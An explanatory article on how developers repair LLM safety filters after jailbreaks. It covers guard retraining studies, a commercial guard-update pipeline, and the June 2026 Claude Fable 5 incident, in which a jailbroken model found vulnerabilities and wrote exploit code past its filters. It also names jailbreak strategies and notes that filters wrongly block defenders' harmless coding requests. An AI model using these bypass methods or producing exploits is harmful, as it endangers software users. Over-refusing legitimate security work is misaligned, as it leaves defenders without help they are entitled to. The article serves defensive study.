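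Before release, the new version has to pass regression tests, which engineers rerun after every change to check that it hasn't broken anything. They need one set of attacks that the system stopped before the change and another of harmless requests. The harmless set has to be very large. If the current filter flags 0.05% of harmless requests, it will flag an average of 0.5 requests in a set of 1,000. A new filter that flags twice as many will average one, which is too small a difference to detect. With 100,000 requests, the averages are 50 and 100, and the difference is obvious.

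Most software companies release a change to a few customers first, in case it causes problems. This is riskier for a security fix, because attackers can keep trying until they reach a part of the service that still runs the old filter. The developer can reduce the risk by first running the new filter on real traffic without acting on its results, then switching customers over quickly and keeping the temporary block until all of them have moved.

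Finally, an outsider attacks the repaired system, because the engineers who repaired it will mostly have tested the variants they thought of. The outsider needs access to the configuration that customers use, which the UK AI Security Institute didn't get when it tried to check OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

### Which layers can change quickly

The time a repair takes depends mainly on where the fault is. These are rough figures for building the change, without the time needed for thorough testing:

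| Layer | What the developer changes | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Account controls | Bans, limits and the list of high-risk accounts | Minutes to hours |
| Threshold | One number | Minutes to hours |
| Guard that reads a written policy | The policy or its examples | Hours |
| Activation probe | The probe's weights, for one protected model | Hours to days |
| Text classifier | The classifier's weights | A day to a few weeks |
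| Refusal training | The protected model itself | Weeks to months, in a new version |

Refusal training is the slowest safeguard to update because it can change how the model behaves on everything else, so the developer has to repeat all of its tests. OpenAI took less than three weeks to restore a missing refusal in GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported the problem, but OpenAI hadn't yet released the model, so no customer depended on the old behaviour.

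Operators can update some guards for new attacks without retraining them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that looks up known jailbreaks in its own databases. A program updates the databases on a schedule the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly, by searching for newly published datasets and papers. No person has to approve the additions. That saves work, but somebody could publish a dataset with false labels in the hope that the program will add it.

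### What a guard can learn from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) is a standard early experiment on repairing a defence quickly instead of building a perfect one. It tested how much a defence could learn from a handful of successful attacks. The experiment used Llama Guard 2, a classifier that reads the prompt, to protect three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) against six jailbreak strategies, including coded messages, gradual conversations and very long prompts full of bad examples.

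For each strategy, the researchers gave the defence one or a few successful attacks. Another language model summarised the trick and wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers call this proliferation. They tested each updated defence on new requests that used the same strategy, then on variants of the strategy it hadn't been given. For the coded-message strategy, one variant used a different code.

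Retraining the guard on the imitations and on harmless prompts was the best of five methods. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on those strategies and more than 15 on unseen variants. Refusals of ordinary WildChat prompts rose only slightly, but the guard had probably never trained on WildChat before, so the rise may have been small partly because retraining exposed it to that kind of text.

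Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the guard on just the single example, repeated, about 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Using a stronger model to write the imitations also helped, but less consistently.

In another method, a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the attack. With one example, these rules cut attack success more than 15-fold on the strategies already seen, but they did noticeably worse on variants. They would work as a temporary block during the retraining.

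Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance, so no attacker could study the repaired guard and look for a way around it. They acknowledge that someone who knows how the repair works might design an attack against it. The method also depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack. It works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the developer has time to step in, but a repair the next day is too late if a single answer can do serious damage.

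### Guards that keep learning

A guard needs training on new attacks as they appear, but each update changes the same weights that store what it learned about earlier ones. Training only on the newest attack may therefore make the guard forget earlier attacks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to avoid it by changing only a small part of the guard at each update. To show why updates are necessary, they tested Llama Guard, which caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts once encoded. Their own guard, built on the small and old GPT-2 model, flags prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two update steps, compared with four for Llama Guard.

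After the last update, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 85% on ordinary prompts, compared with 80% for Llama Guard. The score moved by only 0.4 points either way during the updates. This shows that the guard kept its original training, but it is weaker evidence that the guard still recognised the first new attack after learning the last one.

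*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters that is in commercial use. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in five hours, and checking them takes another three. Training takes about six hours, so the whole update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needs a second round of training. The earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

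To prevent forgetting, Sangfor retrains the guard from its original base model every time, on the examples it has kept from every earlier threat. An automatic gate then compares F1 scores:

- If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data and tries again.
- If it is at least 95, and the score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points, the new version can go into service.
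- In all other cases, the guard gets the second round of training, which penalises its remaining mistakes.

The guard scored 96.7 on its first new threat, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, and still scored 96.2 on it after five more updates. Training on role-play attacks lowered its scores on the four earlier threats by 1.5 to 2 points, and the second round of training recovered most of that loss. But the second round also lowered its score on a mathematical disguise it hadn't yet been trained on, from 73.2 to 68.7. Regression tests normally miss this kind of loss because they cover only known attacks.

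Another weakness of the gate is that it compares each version only with the one before, so six updates could each lose 5 points on an old attack and still pass, for a total loss of 30 points. That didn't happen here, but a developer could prevent it by comparing each version with the best earlier score.

Harmless examples mattered as much as harmful ones. The original guard wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests, and the updated one blocked 1.7%. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further human help. It failed twice on an attack in a language its data-writing models were weak in, and staff took over. It also covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not protect against attacks that build up over a conversation.

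Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, which did fairly well on disguised attacks but scored 18.8 on one new category of harmful content. The prompts in that category looked like ordinary text, so its detector never flagged them and the guard never updated. Sangfor also searches live traffic for unfamiliar topics, but a person still confirms every threat, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system false examples. The comparison comes from the company that sells the product, but it is still good evidence that a small guard can learn to catch new attacks within a day without losing its ability to catch old ones.

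### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The best-documented and most disruptive repair of a leading model's safeguards followed Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and its less guarded counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

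Amazon told Anthropic promptly. The report might have led to an ordinary repair, but on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models.

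The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The department's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent the order.

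Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, tested whether other models could do the same work, and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

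The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more, and it announced a substantial reduction in the cyber filter's false alarms only in September, with Fable 5.1. In July, Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". She argued that the flaws in the software remain whether or not a model is allowed to find them.

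Anthropic also set up a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. It promised to start deploying temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively and notify the government of malicious activity.

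### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the government reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* reports that officials also doubted whether the classifiers did enough to keep Fable's users from reaching the abilities of Mythos. This worry is reasonable for a service that depends on filters, because the model behind them still has the dangerous abilities.

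A frightening claim from Senator Mark Warner was also circulating in Washington that week. He had said the head of the National Security Agency told him that, in an exercise, Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, a blog post about the affair, attributes the claim to several misunderstandings, though it accepts that Mythos gave the testers a lot of help. It adds that some people inside the government got carried away.

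Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had unlocked no special capability, since all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. It described the incident as an intrusion into the safety margin. That is a little generous, because the same post lists finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests the filters are meant to block, not among those in the margin.

Most outside experts who commented publicly agreed with Anthropic about the danger. Moussouris and dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the controls and re-examine its analysis. They also pointed out that the order didn't cover a comparable OpenAI product. Warner, who favours more oversight of AI, criticised the lack of clear rules and questioned whether hostility towards Anthropic had played a part.

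Others focused on the filter's failure. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". He and Anthropic can both be right, since the filter let through something it should have blocked, but what it let through was of little use to an attacker.

Amazon's report was one of several jailbreak claims that summer. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published a jailbreak that spread widely online, and 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* attributes the government's order to that jailbreak rather than to Amazon's report. 0DIN also replayed its catalogue of known jailbreaks and found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut its testing short, so 11 is a minimum. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes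 Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that in launch week Anthropic rejected another public claim, saying the demonstration hadn't got past the classifiers.

None of this shows that Fable 5 gave anyone Mythos-level abilities, and Anthropic says testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The comparison with other models is inconclusive, though, because the same technique might have unlocked more on harder targets. The government could have tested that, but its letter gave no details of its concern. On the published evidence, withdrawing the model from every customer was out of proportion to the flaw.

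### What "over 99%" means

The figure describes one technique, the method in the Amazon report. If Anthropic ran that method many times against the new classifier, fewer than one attempt in a hundred got through. The company says that in those few cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. This is good evidence that a person who copies the method will fail.

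It is much weaker evidence about someone who changes the method. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made or how much they differed. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 300 attempts without a miss to show that the miss rate is probably below 1%. If those attempts were near-copies of one prompt, they would show this only for that prompt.

The rapid response experiment gives an idea of how large the gap could be. Retraining cut attack success by 99.6% on average for strategies the guard had seen and by 93.6% for unseen variants. Suppose a jailbreak worked half the time before a repair of that quality, and that attempts are independent:

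| | Success rate after the repair | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported technique | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| An unseen variant | 3.2% | 28% | 96% |

These figures aren't estimates for Fable 5, because its classifier is far better than Llama Guard 2 and its wide safety margin should also help. But a developer could truthfully report "over 99%" for the first row while the second remained a serious problem.

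The government's retest doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic reports in its post that CAISI found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applied that phrase to the new ones. The old safeguards received the same praise despite missing Amazon's technique, so it can't show how much the repair improved them. Fable 5's clean result on FAR.AI's leaderboard is better evidence of general strength, but that test was static.

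A more useful report on a repair would give the success rate on variants written by people who hadn't seen the training data, along with the number of attempts and the change in false positives.

### How a repair can stop working without anyone noticing

A repaired filter protects users only while the service runs it correctly. If it stops blocking attacks, customers won't complain as they would about a broken feature, because only attackers notice. The service may even seem to have improved, since it refuses fewer requests.

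A configuration error can leave part of a service without the updated safeguards. Suppose one of a company's 50 server groups still loads last month's classifier. If the company sends test attacks at random, it needs about 150 for a 95% chance of reaching the faulty group. If it sends one to each group, it needs only 50 and is certain to reach it. Routine tests should therefore cover every route to the model separately.

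These tests can use a harmless stand-in for a real attack. Antivirus companies have long used the EICAR file, which every scanner should flag, to check that a scanner is running. A test phrase for a language model would similarly show that the filter is connected and can stop an answer. It wouldn't show that the filter recognises real attacks, so the developer also has to replay a sample of those.

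An upgrade to the protected model can break an activation probe even if nobody touches the probe, because the new version may represent the same text with different numbers. Take a toy probe that reads only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. For a harmful exchange, the old model produces 3 and 1, and the new one produces 1 and 3:

old score = 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 4, a probability of 98%

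new score = 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 − 1 = −2, a probability of 12%

After a model upgrade, the probe still returns a plausible score, but it no longer passes the harmful exchange to the next classifier. If the upgrade shifts all the scores, the share of traffic that the probe escalates will change, and a simple alarm on that share will catch the fault. If the shift mainly affects harmful exchanges, the share will hardly change because such exchanges are rare. The developer can then detect the fault only by replaying known attacks through the new model, so the probe should be retrained and retested before every upgrade.

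New products cause the third kind of failure. A team might launch a voice assistant or a browser extension that calls the model directly, while the filter sits in the software behind the older chat app. A repair to that filter doesn't protect the new product. A checklist before launch helps, but a safer design has the model's servers reject any request that arrives without proof that the filters are running. If the team forgets the filter, the new product won't work, and they will notice at once.

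Stored attacks also become less informative as developers train on them. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the summary of an October 2026 talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes programs that continually generate new attacks and send them through the live guard. The programs found harmful prompts that the guard had classified as safe with high confidence and that its stored tests had missed. They also produced so many suspected failures that separating real ones from false alarms became a problem of its own.
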